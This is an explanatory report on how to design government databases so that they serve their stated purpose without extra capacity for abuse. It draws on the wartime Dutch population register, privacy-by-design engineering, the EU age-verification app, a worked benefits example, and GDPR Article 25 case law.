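# Separating a Government System's Legitimate Function from Its Capacity for Abuse

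## What a system is for and what it could be used for

Governments build information systems for particular jobs, such as keeping track of residents, checking who may vote, finding stolen cars, or warning people who have met someone with an infectious disease. Such a system can usually do more than its job requires. An office that needs to look up one applicant at a time may end up with a database that can also list every member of a religious minority, and whoever controls the office later may want that list. Separating a system's legitimate function from its capacity for abuse means working out what the job requires and building as little beyond that as possible. The Dutch population register under German occupation is one of the most cited cases in which a system's extra capability led to harm.

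### The Dutch population register

Every Dutch municipality has had to keep a register of its residents since 1850. The early volumes recorded each resident's name, relation to the head of the household, date and place of birth, marital status, church, occupation, and dates of arrival and departure (Stadsarchief Delft, 2019). Municipalities needed these records for their own administration. The national statistics office used them for population statistics and for each municipality's official head count. A municipality's share of central funds and the size of its council depend on that count (CBS, 2007). A decree of 1936 replaced the old family records with a separate card for each person, and all municipalities had to be using the cards by 1 January 1940.

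The officials behind the cards hoped to do more than keep orderly records. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) recounts that in 1938 H. W. Methorst, then head of the statistics office, wrote of a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and serve social researchers as well as municipal clerks. In 1936, Methorst and Jacobus Lentz, who ran the national inspectorate of population registers during the occupation, had imagined records so full that one could speak of "a paper human who represents the natural human", a line that opens Young's *Administration II*.

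Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. The government fled to Britain, the senior civil servants stayed at their posts, and by July the occupiers wanted a list of all Jews by name. They first planned to compile it from the municipal registers, without involving the Jews themselves. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, describes how Lentz talked them out of it. The cards recorded whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the occupiers classified people by their grandparents, and tracing descent through the older registers would take years. So in January 1941 the German administration ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to fill in a form. Few refused, and Tammes writes that many people assumed the authorities could easily find the same facts in government files or in the congregations' own records.

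Officials then used the ordinary register to find Jewish residents. Clerks marked their cards and, as Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* describes, added a tab to each to make it quick to find. The addresses on the 1941 forms went out of date as people moved, but the registers stayed current because municipalities routinely recorded moves. In 1942 the German security police had municipalities draw up new lists of Jewish residents with exact addresses, and by that summer the lists were going to the office that organised the deportations. Most Jews received their summons at those addresses, or police came for them there. In March 1942 Lentz also passed on a German request that mayors look for people who had failed to register, by checking every card with a Jewish religion entry, every Jewish-sounding name and the relatives of known Jews. Tammes could not establish how many mayors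 did this or how many people it exposed.

### How much the register added to the death rate

Of the 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Nazis classed as full Jews, 27 percent survived, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France (Croes 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*). Many historians partly attribute the gap to the register. Seltzer and Anderson agree, noting that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that the refugees had avoided registration. Croes's figures weaken that suggestion. Croes and Tammes matched wartime lists covering 126,619 people against a memorial book of the dead and found no difference in survival nationally between Jews of German and Dutch nationality, though those of other nationalities survived more often. As far as Croes could tell, hardly anyone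 had refused to register.

Tammes tested the link between registration and deaths more directly, across 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Where all Jews were registered before the deportations, the share killed ranged from 18 percent in Bulgaria to 92 percent in Kavala, in Bulgarian-held Greece. Four places had no registration. In Denmark, more than 90 percent survived, but in the other three at least 90 percent died, many of them shot close to home by killing squads that relied on local helpers to identify them. Overall, the fitted trend was toward more deaths where there was less registration, which is unexpected but could easily be chance (p = 0.196). Within the Netherlands, every municipality kept the same kind of register and cooperated, yet survival ranged from 20 percent in the province of Drenthe to almost 56 percent in Zeeland.

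Tammes concludes that registration by itself had no significant effect, but the comparison probably doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The killings in the east show that mass murder was possible without a register, but they are little evidence of what a register did in a country where the occupier summoned people and deported them by train. Every Dutch municipality had registration, so it cannot explain why their death tolls differed, but it could have raised the toll in all of them. Tammes allows that the high Dutch figure seems partly due to registration, and gives an example. In 1941, 18,886 people had declared that they were married to a non-Jew, which later became a ground for exemption from deportation. Lentz's inspectorate thought the total too high, the occupiers demanded fresh declarations, and by late November 1942 only about 9,500 people had made one. Without the count,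 thousands more might have qualified for exemption.

Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, emphasize other factors: the German police's sole control of the deportations, deception such as exemptions that the police later withdrew, and how late the Dutch networks for hiding people formed. Croes's own view, that registration could at most make the persecution easier to carry out, best fits the evidence.

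### Which parts the register needed

Even if the register only made the work easier, it matters which parts of it did so. The Netherlands could do without the religion entry and eventually dropped it. From 1983 residents had the right to have it removed from their cards, and when an electronic register replaced the cards in 1994, municipalities carried over neither religion nor occupation. According to CBS, the quality of both entries had never been very high.

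Churches like to know when their members move or die, so one use of the entry was worth keeping. The 1994 decree, published in the official gazette Staatsblad (1994), provides for this use through a code on the person's record, on condition that enough denominations take part that nobody can trace the code to any one of them. A joint office of the churches requests the code when someone belongs to a participating body, under rules published by RvIG, the agency in charge of the register. A little of the old capacity remains, because the code still separates members of some denomination from everyone else, but an official can no longer use it to identify Jews.

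Unlike religion, names and addresses are essential to a register of residents. The police also worked from them in 1942, so leaving religion off the cards before the war would not have stopped the deportations. The occupiers took their classification from the 1941 forms, and the congregations had their own membership lists. Omitting religion would have made the forms harder to check, though, and might have weakened the belief that the authorities already knew people's religion.

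### The terms

A system's *function* is what it must do to serve its stated public purpose. Its *latent capacity for abuse* is the harm it can do as built, whether or not anyone intends that harm. The Dutch cards had that capacity in 1938, when their builders were thinking about municipal paperwork. In this report, "builder" means any agency, contractor, engineer or AI model that designs or writes a system.

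*Purpose specification* means stating exactly what personal data will be used for before collecting them. The 1980 privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development gave the idea its standard form. It matters a great deal how narrowly the builder states the purpose. According to DataEthics' *Population improvement 2.0*, Methorst wanted to use statistics for the planning and improvement of the population. Almost any entry on a card counts as necessary for a purpose that wide. Once the purpose is narrow enough, working out what the system needs to fulfil it is a separate skill.

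Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, places two related duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Under *purpose limitation*, a controller that has collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Under *data minimisation*, it may process only the data that the purpose requires. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) explains both as precautions that limit unnecessary collection in anticipation of harm and keep some balance of power between people and those who hold their data.

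*Function creep* is the spread of a system to uses beyond the one it was built for. Critics and scholars use the term, but it is not a statutory one. It covers both well-meant and sinister extensions. What happened in the Netherlands was more abrupt than the word "creep" suggests.

### Limits by rule and limits by design

Organisations have traditionally enforced purpose limitation through procedures such as policies, permissions, audits and penalties. *Designing for Data Protection*, a chapter by Troncoso and Lueks written for humanitarian agencies, describes a stricter form called *technical purpose limitation*, in which a system's design ensures that the system as a whole can serve only its stated purpose. The people whose data it holds then don't need to trust its operators, because the protection holds even against operators who mean harm.

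The electronic Dutch register has limits of both kinds. An organisation that wants data from it must convince the interior minister, who authorises transfers, that its task requires the data. This is a limit by rule, and another minister could be more lenient about the same request. The church code is a limit by design, because the register does not record denomination and so no minister can authorise a search by it.

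The difference between restricting the use of information and not collecting it matters when the people in charge change. In 1940 the Netherlands lost its government, and within months the occupiers were making law by decree, while most of the officials who ran the registers kept working. Tammes found no municipality that sabotaged the registration of Jews, and one German official wrote in praise of the municipalities' diligence. A confidentiality rule would have held only until someone with the power to waive it did so. If information has never been collected, someone has to go out and collect it before it can be used.

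Ordinary modernisation can also erode a system's design limits. CBS notes that each record in the electronic register carries identification numbers for the person's parents, partners and children, which lets it link whole families. With paper records, this was possible only on a very small scale. The same links can be used to trace descent, a search that Lentz told the Germans would take years. The register no longer records religion, but sorting the population by parents' birthplace would now be much easier.

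### Whether abuse is a matter for the law alone

Many lawyers and policy writers argue that any useful tool can be abused, so parliaments and courts should decide who may use it and for what. Biega and Finck collect several versions of this view. Some writers hold that because data now accumulates everywhere, regulators should focus on its use rather than its collection. Others would abandon purpose limitation altogether because reusing data can be valuable. Recordings from voice-operated devices, for example, may help predict illness. An engineer who removes a capability on a guess that a future government will abuse it also deprives the present public of its benefits, without having been elected to make that choice.

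The history of occupied France gives this view some support. France had held no religious census since 1872, and nobody knew how many Jews lived there, yet by 1941 the authorities had registered them simply by ordering them to report. If the lack of a religion entry made so little difference in France, a builder might well ask why anyone should bother to leave it out.

A system's design determines how much an abuser has to change, and how visibly. If the Dutch cards had recorded descent, Lentz's clerks could have compiled a list of Jews in private. Because the cards did not, the occupiers had to publish a decree ordering Jews to register. The forms took from February to May to come in, and Lentz's office found fault with the returns of 324 of the 526 municipalities that sent any. In Denmark the occupiers had no list at all. In August and September 1943, thieves and then German soldiers went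 after the Jewish community's papers, but its board had already moved them to public archives, and the searchers found little. Word of the planned arrests got out, and some 7,200 of about 8,000 Jews reached Sweden by boat.

A design limit gives people time and makes abuse more visible, but that helps only those who can act on what they see, and sometimes it is not enough. Danish Jews had a warning and could cross the water to neutral Sweden. Dutch Jews saw the decree ordering them to register, but they did not know what would follow, and almost all obeyed. In Athens, the retreating Italians had destroyed the lists of names and the rabbi refused to supply new ones, so the Germans ordered Jews to register at the synagogue. In March 1944, the Germans deported Jews from the city.

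Limiting a system's capacity for abuse often takes little away from its function, however. Biega and Finck review experiments on search engines, recommendation systems and image recognition in which adding more data brought smaller and smaller gains, and they conclude that such systems could use much less data than they do. Law and engineering also overlap more than the objection assumes, since Article 25 of the GDPR makes protective design a legal duty. The objection does hold for data like the Dutch addresses, which have an *inseparable capacity* for abuse that no builder can remove without removing the function as well. Protecting such data depends on rules about who may ask for it and on officials who are prepared to refuse.

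## How to work out from a specification what a system needs

Whether a system's capacity for abuse can be removed depends a great deal on how its purpose is worded. A system for registering residents needs their addresses, but one that only counts them does not. Troncoso and Lueks offer a procedure for turning a client's request into a purpose and then judging a design against that purpose. The aid organisations they write for mostly buy their software, so much of the procedure consists of questions a non-engineer can ask. For the design work itself, Troncoso and Lueks refer readers to a method by Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, which *Systematic Privacy by Design Engineering* (Troncoso, 2017) demonstrates on road tolls.

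### Finding the purpose

Troncoso and Lueks have the designer start with no data and add only what the system needs to do its job. Practical constraints may force some additions later, but Troncoso and Lueks expect the total to stay below what legal compliance alone would permit. By contrast, designers typically plan to collect as much as they can, thinking it may be useful one day, and then cut back to what the law and their storage allow.

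This only works if the designer knows what the system is for. Clients tend to overestimate what technology can do for them, and conversations with them turn up many purposes at once. The analyst has to find the problem that made someone want the system and separate it from functions that would merely be convenient or would solve some other problem. Until that is done, no one can judge which purposes a single design can serve without exposing data that someone could abuse.

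The main example is the Covid app. "Perform contact tracing" covers several purposes, since human contact tracers warn people who may have caught the disease, look for the source of an infection, study how it spreads, and check that people stay in quarantine. A builder who takes the phrase literally may have to give health authorities names, phone numbers, locations and chains of infection. If the purpose is to "notify contacts of index cases", an index case being a person who has tested positive, the authorities need none of this, because each phone can calculate whether it was near an infected person's phone. A health ministry might well use the two phrases interchangeably without noticing that they describe different systems.

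A narrow purpose can still require a lot of personal data. The purpose of the German check-in app Luca was to give health authorities the names and phone numbers of people who had visited the same place as an infected person. No design could have served that purpose while keeping names from the authorities. Objections needed to come earlier, when people could still ask whether the authorities needed the names or only needed the visitors to get a warning.

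Some purposes are so vague that they justify almost anything. Troncoso and Lueks mention "improving customer experience", which lets the maker of a flashlight app collect the phone's battery level and the number of other apps running. "Improving service delivery" could justify similar collection by a government department.

### Listing and sorting the risks

Once the purpose is settled, the analyst lists what could go wrong, starting with the data. For each item that the system produces, stores or processes, the analyst asks who could be harmed if it leaked. Troncoso and Lueks advise ignoring at this stage whether the item sits on a phone or a central server, and including data that aren't about people. A check-in system, for instance, needs data on which places exist. When the database of one such system in Australia leaked, it revealed the locations of defence sites and domestic violence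 shelters.

Because this method can miss things, the analyst also starts from possible harms and works back to how the system could cause them. For example, civil society groups worried that contact tracing would stigmatise people, which suggests a risk that someone could use the system to map infections by neighbourhood. Such a map could turn people against an immigrant district even though it names nobody. The system could also cause harm without leaking data. People who receive a warning are supposed to stay at home, so anyone able to send false warnings could confine people at will.

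Abuse cases, a technique from requirements engineering, can help with this step. Engineers often describe a feature with a use case, a short account of someone using it successfully. An abuse case has the same form, but the user is hostile. *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a literature review, lists misuse diagrams among the tools researchers use to organise requirements and threats.

In a government system the hostile user is often the operator. Agrawal, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications*, consider the biggest threat to privacy in public databases to be insiders who quietly go through records, logs and audit trails to profile people, perhaps at the request of someone influential within the state. So if a feature reads "a clerk can search by surname", the abuse case might be "a clerk under orders searches for surnames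 common in a minority". Lentz passed on a German request for much the same search in 1942. If an administrator can export search results, the abuse case is a new minister who orders an export of everyone's records. These operators have valid passwords and are following instructions, so ordinary security measures won't stop them.

The analyst then separates the risks inherent in the system's purpose from those added by its design. For example, someone who gets a warning and met only one other person that day can guess who was infected. No design that warns people can prevent that. But in the phone-based app that Troncoso and Lueks describe, the design adds another risk. Only infected users upload anything to the central server, so whoever runs it can tell from network addresses which users tested positive. Warning people doesn't require anyone to know that. Designers add such risks because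 they don't know how to avoid them, or because the safer version would run too slowly.

A design achieves technical purpose limitation when the only risks left are those the purpose itself creates. If a design can't achieve this, Troncoso and Lueks say the client can either decide that the risks are too large and drop the system, or build it knowing that only rules will control part of the harm.

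### The choices that fix capacity

Suppose a government wants to charge drivers according to how far and where they drive. In the obvious design, a box in each car reports its position to the toll operator, which works out the bill. The operator then holds a record of everyone's movements, and drivers have to trust the operator with it. Troncoso's method is to separate the parts of the system that the driver controls from those that the operator controls, and work out what information has to pass between them. Here the box can calculate the bill itself, so it only has to send the amount due. The operator still needs assurance that the box hasn't undercounted, which requires specialist cryptography.

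Removing the names from the location records would be cheaper but would not protect drivers much. Troncoso cites a study of hourly phone locations for 1.5 million people, in which four locations and their times were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

In the talk *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), Diaz compared the toll with an online petition. Both designs minimise data, but they hide opposite things. A toll operator must know who the drivers are to bill them but doesn't need to know where they went, while a petition site has to publish what people voted for without needing to know who they are.

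Several choices determine how a system could be abused, including what its answers reveal and whom it covers. If a system holds records only on people with open cases, nobody can use it to look up anyone else. But loading the whole population is often easier than keeping a list of the relevant people up to date, so coverage can grow just for convenience.

What triggers a query also matters. It could be a case number, a court order, an action by the person concerned, or just a name typed in by a clerk. A trigger limits abuse only if the computer checks it, so a "reason for search" box that accepts whatever the clerk writes does not limit abuse.

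The answer can be a whole record, a single field, a yes or no, or a count. *Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice* (2024) points out that data minimisation applies to personal data and does not limit how much data a system processes overall. A planning office may be able to work with large amounts of statistics and no individual records, provided that nobody can identify a person from the figures.

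Where the computation runs matters as much as what data it uses. Troncoso and Lueks use this point to show a weakness in data minimisation as a test. One contact-tracing system might keep records of who met whom on a central server, while another leaves them on people's phones. Both systems, taken as a whole, collect and store contact data, so the test doesn't distinguish them. Yet only the central version lets an official read everyone's contacts. An analyst can identify this difference by considering what each party could do with the data it can access.

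*A Guide to Privacy by Design* (2019), from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), also covers how long a system keeps data and whether anyone can link them. It recommends strict time limits, a mechanism to ensure deletion, and barriers against linking separate data sources without authorisation. Deletion reduces what a future government inherits, but it doesn't stop an operator from copying the data every day. Linking can turn individually trivial answers into a history of someone's life if they all carry the same identifier.

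Finally, if one administrator can extend the retention period or switch off the requirement for a case number, the system's capacity is whatever its loosest settings allow. Agrawal and colleagues would therefore put access under an independent regulator. They also warn that encryption leaves serious risks from insiders when the authority that holds the data also holds the keys.

Diaz cautioned against turning methods like this into compliance checklists, and the choices do depend on one another. For example, a yes-or-no answer reveals very little unless the operator can ask unlimited questions.

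### Proving an age without showing a document

*Selective disclosure* means revealing one fact from a document and hiding the rest. A shop assistant who checks a customer's identity card needs to know only whether the customer is over 18, but also sees a name and a date of birth. This rarely matters in a shop, because the assistant will soon forget these details, but a website can keep a copy of them.

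*How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (Reuters, 2026) describes an app, developed by the European Commission, that gives websites only the fact they need. A user proves their age once to an issuer approved by their country, such as a bank, a post office or a digital identity provider. When the user later visits a restricted site, the site receives only a yes or a no on whether the user is old enough. The issuer doesn't learn which site the user visited, each proof works only once, and no central EU database records ages or who verified whom.

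Selective disclosure alone would not achieve all of this. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) lists two more properties that a digital credential needs: *issuer unlinkability*, which prevents the issuer from tracking where people use their proofs, and *verifier unlinkability*, which prevents websites from using the proofs to build a profile of someone.

The cryptography determines how well an app provides these properties. *ANNEX 2* of ageverification.dev's 2025 technical requirements includes one method, which uses salted hashes. The issuer scrambles each fact together with a random number, the salt, and signs the list of results. To prove one fact, the user reveals it along with its salt, and the site checks that the two produce an entry on the signed list. But the signed list looks the same every time, so sites could use it to recognise a returning visitor. The issuer therefore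 has to supply proofs in batches, and the phone discards each one after use.

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the phone proves to the site that it holds a valid signed proof of age without showing the document, so the site receives nothing it could recognise later. The project made this method mandatory in August 2026, according to its technical site, ageverification.dev, but kept plain presentation of the signed document as a fallback. The fallback is a good subject for an abuse case, because an issuer that kept copies of the documents it signed could compare them with a site's records and work out who had visited. The risk depends on who can trigger the fallback and how often it happens.

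Even perfect proofs would not fully protect users' privacy. According to analyses cited in *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites, metadata and the sites' own practices can make visits linkable again. People who log in to a social network under their own names have already identified themselves to it, though the app would at least spare them from sending it a passport scan.

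As of early December 2026, the app is still being introduced. The European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification* dates the blueprint to July 2025 and the finished version to April 2026. Member states may translate and adapt the app but not alter its privacy features. Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain are the pilot countries, and the Commission expected the app to be available across the EU by the end of 2026. Countries can also build the age check into their national digital identity wallets, which are due by 24 December. Biometric Update's *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public* reports that only Denmark, France and Italy had live wallets in late November.

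The app's uses are growing. It was first used to prove that someone is over 18, for pornography, gambling and alcohol, and the Commission notes that it can easily handle other thresholds, such as 13 or 65. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the law would require social media and video platforms to check the age of anyone opening a new account, using the EU tool or an equivalent public one.

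Meineck (2026) reports in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, thinks the planned checks go too far and the technology is not yet mature. The supervisor welcomes the proposal's ban on using age checks to identify or track people. The supervisor also says the duty to check ages should start only once the privacy-preserving tools are in place (Biometric Update's *EDPS calls for limits on age estimation in EU KIDS Act*). The app's design limits what each check reveals but not how many parts of life come to require one, which legislators will have to decide.

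### A worked example: checking benefit claims

In an invented example, a benefits ministry writes in its specification, "The system shall give our 3,000 caseworkers access to the tax records of the country's 10 million residents so that they can check benefit claims." There are 200,000 claimants, and the benefit goes to people whose income last year was below a fixed limit.

Take the sentence clause by clause:

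- "Our 3,000 caseworkers" becomes "the caseworker assigned to the claim". Each handles about 67 claims, and has no reason to see the others.
- "Access to" becomes "may send one request per claim per year". A caseworker needs an answer, and access would also allow browsing.
- "The tax records" becomes "whether last year's income was below the limit". A full record might also show someone's employer, medical costs or donations to a church, and the rule uses none of these.
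- "The country's 10 million residents" becomes "the claimant". The other 98 percent of residents have not applied for anything.
- "Check benefit claims" becomes "confirm that a claimant meets the income limit". If the ministry also hopes to detect fraud rings or study poverty, those are separate purposes and need their own specifications.

The table compares a bulk copy of the tax database with two narrower designs.

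| Design | Full tax records sent to the benefits office | Records of people who claim nothing | What one caseworker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk copy | 10,000,000 | 9,800,000 | All 10,000,000 records |
| One query per claim, full record returned | 200,000 | 0 | About 67 records |
| One query per claim, yes or no returned | 0 | 0 | About 67 one-word answers |

In the last design, all the answers together would fit into 25 kilobytes, at one bit each.

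The figures for the two narrower designs hold only if the tax office's computer checks every request against a list of open claims and the caseworkers assigned to them. If caseworkers can type in any name, they can again look up all 10 million people, only more slowly. A dishonest caseworker might also open a false claim in a neighbour's name. To prevent that, the system could require claimants to confirm their claims before it sends any request.

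The yes-or-no design can also be abused. If caseworkers could set the income limit in each request, they could ask whether someone earned less than 500,000 euros, then less than 250,000, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions are enough to find any income up to about a million euros to the nearest euro (2^20 is 1,048,576). The tax office therefore has to set the limit itself and refuse repeat requests.

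Some risks remain. The benefits office learns whether each claimant is under the limit, which the system's purpose requires. The tax office also learns who has claimed benefits, but only because of how the system is designed. Private set intersection, a cryptographic way to find the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest, might reduce what the tax office learns. The tax office could instead delete each request after answering it, but then there would be no log in which to spot false claims. An outside auditor could hold the log, but then one more organisation would have a list of claimants.

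A bare "no" is also hard to contest. If 5 percent of claimants disputed their result and the caseworker needed the full record each time, the benefits office would receive 10,000 records. Those claimants would lose privacy, but that is a thousandth of the number of records in the bulk copy, and claimants could avoid the disclosure by bringing in their own tax statements.

### Limits, and what to ask the client

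Troncoso and Lueks acknowledge that their approach can be hard to apply. Many software teams work out requirements as they go along, and it is hard to design limits around a purpose that has to stay flexible. Teams also build systems from other companies' components, whose interfaces determine what data go in and out. In the benefits example, the tax office's old software might only be able to return whole records. The builder would then have to add a component inside the tax office that reduces each record to a yes or a no. Protection also has to hold at every layer, because an app that conceals who is infected can still reveal it through its network traffic.

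Cost is another obstacle. Troncoso describes cryptographic solutions as well understood but expensive and dependent on expertise, and anonymisation as cheap but difficult to design and evaluate. A design tuned for one task is often hard to reuse for another, so serving several purposes may take several systems. Once a system exists, people also want to use it for more things. When Covid apps gained a check-in function for indoor spaces, people immediately suggested using it to enforce capacity limits in bars and restaurants.

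AEPD is more optimistic, calling the supposed conflict between privacy and functionality contrived and telling organisations to look for solutions that serve both. The benefits example supports this, as a yes or no is also quicker for a caseworker to use than a tax record. AEPD's view is less convincing where a client really needs several functions from one system. Troncoso and Lueks accept that such a system may have to rely on policy and regulation alone to prevent abuse, which may not be enough in some of the places where people will use it.

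Often the specification is simply too vague to say which situation applies. The builder then has to go back to the client, and these questions cover most of what the method needs:

- What goes wrong at the moment that this system is supposed to fix?
- Which of the functions on the list could be missing without the system failing at that?
- Whose data does it need, and how many of those people will ever be of interest?
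- What has to happen before anyone may run a query, and can a computer verify that it has happened?
- What will the person who receives the answer decide, and what is the least they need to know to decide it?
- After what date will nobody need the data?
- Who could loosen any of these limits later, and who would find out?

Clients sometimes reply that they might need the data later, which usually means they have not settled on a purpose for it. The builder can leave the data out and treat any later request as a new specification, with its own list of risks and abuse cases.

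## What Article 25 of the GDPR requires of state databases

European Union law requires a public body to consider what a database of people needs before building it. Article 25(1) of the GDPR requires the controller to design data protection into a system, and Article 25(2) limits what the system may do by default. The main official interpretation is *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the law.

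### The duty to design

Article 25(1) requires the controller to adopt technical and organisational measures that put principles such as data minimisation into effect. The duty starts when the controller is deciding how the system will work, including what software to buy, and lasts as long as the system runs. The law does not prescribe any particular technology. Its one example of a measure is pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. The EDPB judges a measure by whether it works in the particular system, and the controller must be able to show that it does.

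When choosing measures, the controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and how likely and how serious the risks to people are. The EDPB lets a controller such as a ministry pick the cheaper of two effective measures, but doesn't accept cost as a reason to have none. The European Data Protection Supervisor took the same view in its *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018), writing that neither cost nor the limits of available technology can excuse inadequate protection.

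Article 25 also applies to old systems. According to the EDPB, a controller that can't bring an old system into compliance can't use it to process personal data.

### The defaults

Under paragraph 2, a system must by default process only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, notes that this duty, unlike the first, apparently has no allowance for cost or context. It applies to four things:

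- The amount of data, which includes how detailed they are. If an age band is enough, the controller may not collect a date of birth.
- The extent of processing. Needing data for one operation does not entitle the controller to perform others on them, or to repeat the operation as often as it likes.
- The storage period. The system should have a routine that deletes or anonymises data once the purpose no longer requires them.
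- Accessibility. In the EDPB's hospital example, only staff treating a patient can open the file, and after discharge and billing access shrinks to a few people in each department.

In another of the EDPB's examples, a transport company wants to use ticket scans to plan timetables. The ticket number could identify a passenger who lives in a sparsely populated area, so the company stores each trip without it. Where the route alone might still identify someone, the company removes the beginning and end of the trip, and it can still plan its timetables.

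The EDPB tells controllers who buy ready-made software to switch off any function that has no legal basis or doesn't fit the purpose of the processing. But the function is still installed, so a later minister can have it switched on again.

Other parts of the guidelines go further, recommending hashing, encryption and other technical measures to make data harder to repurpose, and advising against connecting datasets for incompatible purposes. They also say that no employee should have access to everything held about one person, much less about a whole category of people. Together these measures would come close to technical purpose limitation. But the EDPB describes its lists as neither exhaustive nor binding, so an agency could leave out some of the measures and still comply.

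Like Troncoso and Lueks, the EDPB expects the controller to settle the purpose first. The controller then asks whether it needs personal data at all and, if so, whether fewer, less detailed or aggregated data would be enough. A bank assessing a loan, for example, doesn't need its own connection to the tax authority, because applicants can bring their tax documents. But the EDPB largely leaves the choice of purpose to the controller, so long as the purpose is specific, explicit and legitimate, and doesn't ask the builder to question it.

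### Who has to comply

Article 25 binds the controller, which for a state database is usually a ministry or an agency, not the company that writes the software. Recital 78, in the GDPR's preamble, says only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account, which the European Data Protection Supervisor called a serious limitation. Contractors that process data for an agency are affected indirectly, because the agency may use only those that can guarantee suitable measures.

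Public purchasing could have closed much of this gap. Bygrave recounts that the European Parliament wanted to make data protection by design a condition of public tenders, but the Commission's and the Council's drafts did not include this. Under the final preamble, tenders should take the principle "into consideration", with no indication of how much weight it should have. The EDPB gives firmer advice that controllers shouldn't buy systems that don't support compliance, since they will have to answer for the failure. This advice helps when a seller offers a ministry more capability than it wants, but it helps less when the ministry itself asks for the extra capability, because the ministry is the only party with a direct duty to refuse it.

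Police and prosecutors follow a separate law, Directive 2016/680, when they process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Its Article 20 repeats Article 25 almost word for word, and the EDPB interprets the two in the same way. Bygrave found two small differences. Article 20 doesn't mention certification schemes, which controllers can use under the GDPR to help show compliance, and the directive's preamble adds that the choice of measures should not depend solely on economic considerations. Because a directive takes effect through national legislation, anyone building a system for the police also has to read the national statute. Neither law covers national security.

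### Whether statistics need names: the Huber case

Two judgments show how the EU Court of Justice tests whether a government needs the data it wants. They apply the requirement of necessity, which Article 25 requires controllers to build into their systems, but not Article 25 itself. The earlier one, *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), interprets a clause of the old Data Protection Directive that allows processing necessary for a public task. The GDPR kept this clause.

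Heinz Huber, an Austrian, moved to Germany in 1996 to work as a self-employed insurance agent. Germany kept a central register of foreigners who stayed for more than three months. An entry could include marital status, passport details, border crossings, residence status, asylum decisions and suspected drug or immigration offences, as well as religion if the person had volunteered it. Germans appeared only in about 7,700 district registers, which held less information. Certain authorities could also make "group applications" to the central register, asking for data on everyone who shared some characteristic, though data protection regulators had to be notified of each disclosure.

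In 2000 Huber asked the authorities to delete his data, arguing that the register discriminated against him because there was no equivalent for Germans. They refused. A court in Cologne sided with him, the government appealed, and the appeal court referred the question to the EU Court.

The register had three uses, and the Court examined each separately. The first was enforcing the rules on residence. Citizens of one EU country have a right to live in another only under certain conditions, so the authorities need some data to check whether a person meets them. The Court allowed a central register for this use if it contained only the data those rules required and if centralisation made the rules work more effectively. Only authorities responsible for residence could have access. The Court left the German court to decide whether the register met these conditions.

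The second use was statistics. The Court accepted that governments may need exact figures on migration, but producing them requires only anonymous information, so storing named records for that purpose could never count as necessary.

The third use was fighting crime, which the old directive did not cover, so the Court applied the ban on discrimination by nationality. Because fighting crime means prosecuting offenders whatever their nationality, Germany could not systematically process data for this purpose on citizens of other EU countries while excluding its own.

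The Court considered separately what each purpose required. It also held that "necessary" has a single meaning throughout the EU, so a government can't define the word to suit itself.

Even so, the judgment removes less capacity for abuse than it first appears to. The ruling on statistics only gets rid of records that have no other justification, so a named record stays in the database if the residence office may keep it. The test for residence is also rather lenient. The Court said that a central register could be necessary even if the district registers already contained all the relevant data, provided the central one worked better, as most central databases do in some respect. Germany could in principle have answered the discrimination objection by adding its own citizens to a police register, which would have made the register larger. The Court did not rule on group applications, though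 they were the function most like the search for Jewish residents in the Dutch registers.

### An open-ended request: the Latvian car advertisements

The second judgment, in case C-175/20, concerned a Latvian website where people advertised used cars. According to Barbey's *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales* (2022), sellers had to enter details such as their name, phone number, and the car's make and model, chassis number and price. The tax authority had access to this information until the company running the site cut it off.

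On 28 August 2018 the authority asked the company to restore its access to the chassis numbers on the site and to provide details of every passenger car advertised between 14 July and 31 August. It gave the company until 3 September to comply, according to the law firm Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*. Lexxion's *‘SS’ SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* reports that if the company could not restore access, it was to send the information at the start of every month. The request set no end date for these deliveries.

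According to *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* (Mikiver and Siitam, 2024), the authority wanted to find out which of the site's customers might be breaking tax law. It was not investigating any particular seller. It relied on a Latvian statute that obliged advertising sites to hand over, on request, any information they had on taxable persons who had placed advertisements. The company went to court, arguing that this violated the GDPR.

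The EU Court ruled on 24 February 2022 that the GDPR applies to such a request but does not in principle forbid it. According to Wahl (2022), in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*, the data must be necessary for the specific purpose and cover a period no longer than strictly necessary. Collection without a time limit might still be permissible, depending on the circumstances. The Latvian court had to apply these conditions to the facts.

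A builder could use the same conditions to look for a narrower request. If the authority mainly wanted to find unregistered dealers, the site could count the advertisements placed from each phone number and report only the sellers above a threshold. People selling a single car would then never appear in the tax authority's files. The Court didn't require this, but an authority that had never considered a similar option would find it hard to show that it needed every seller's details.

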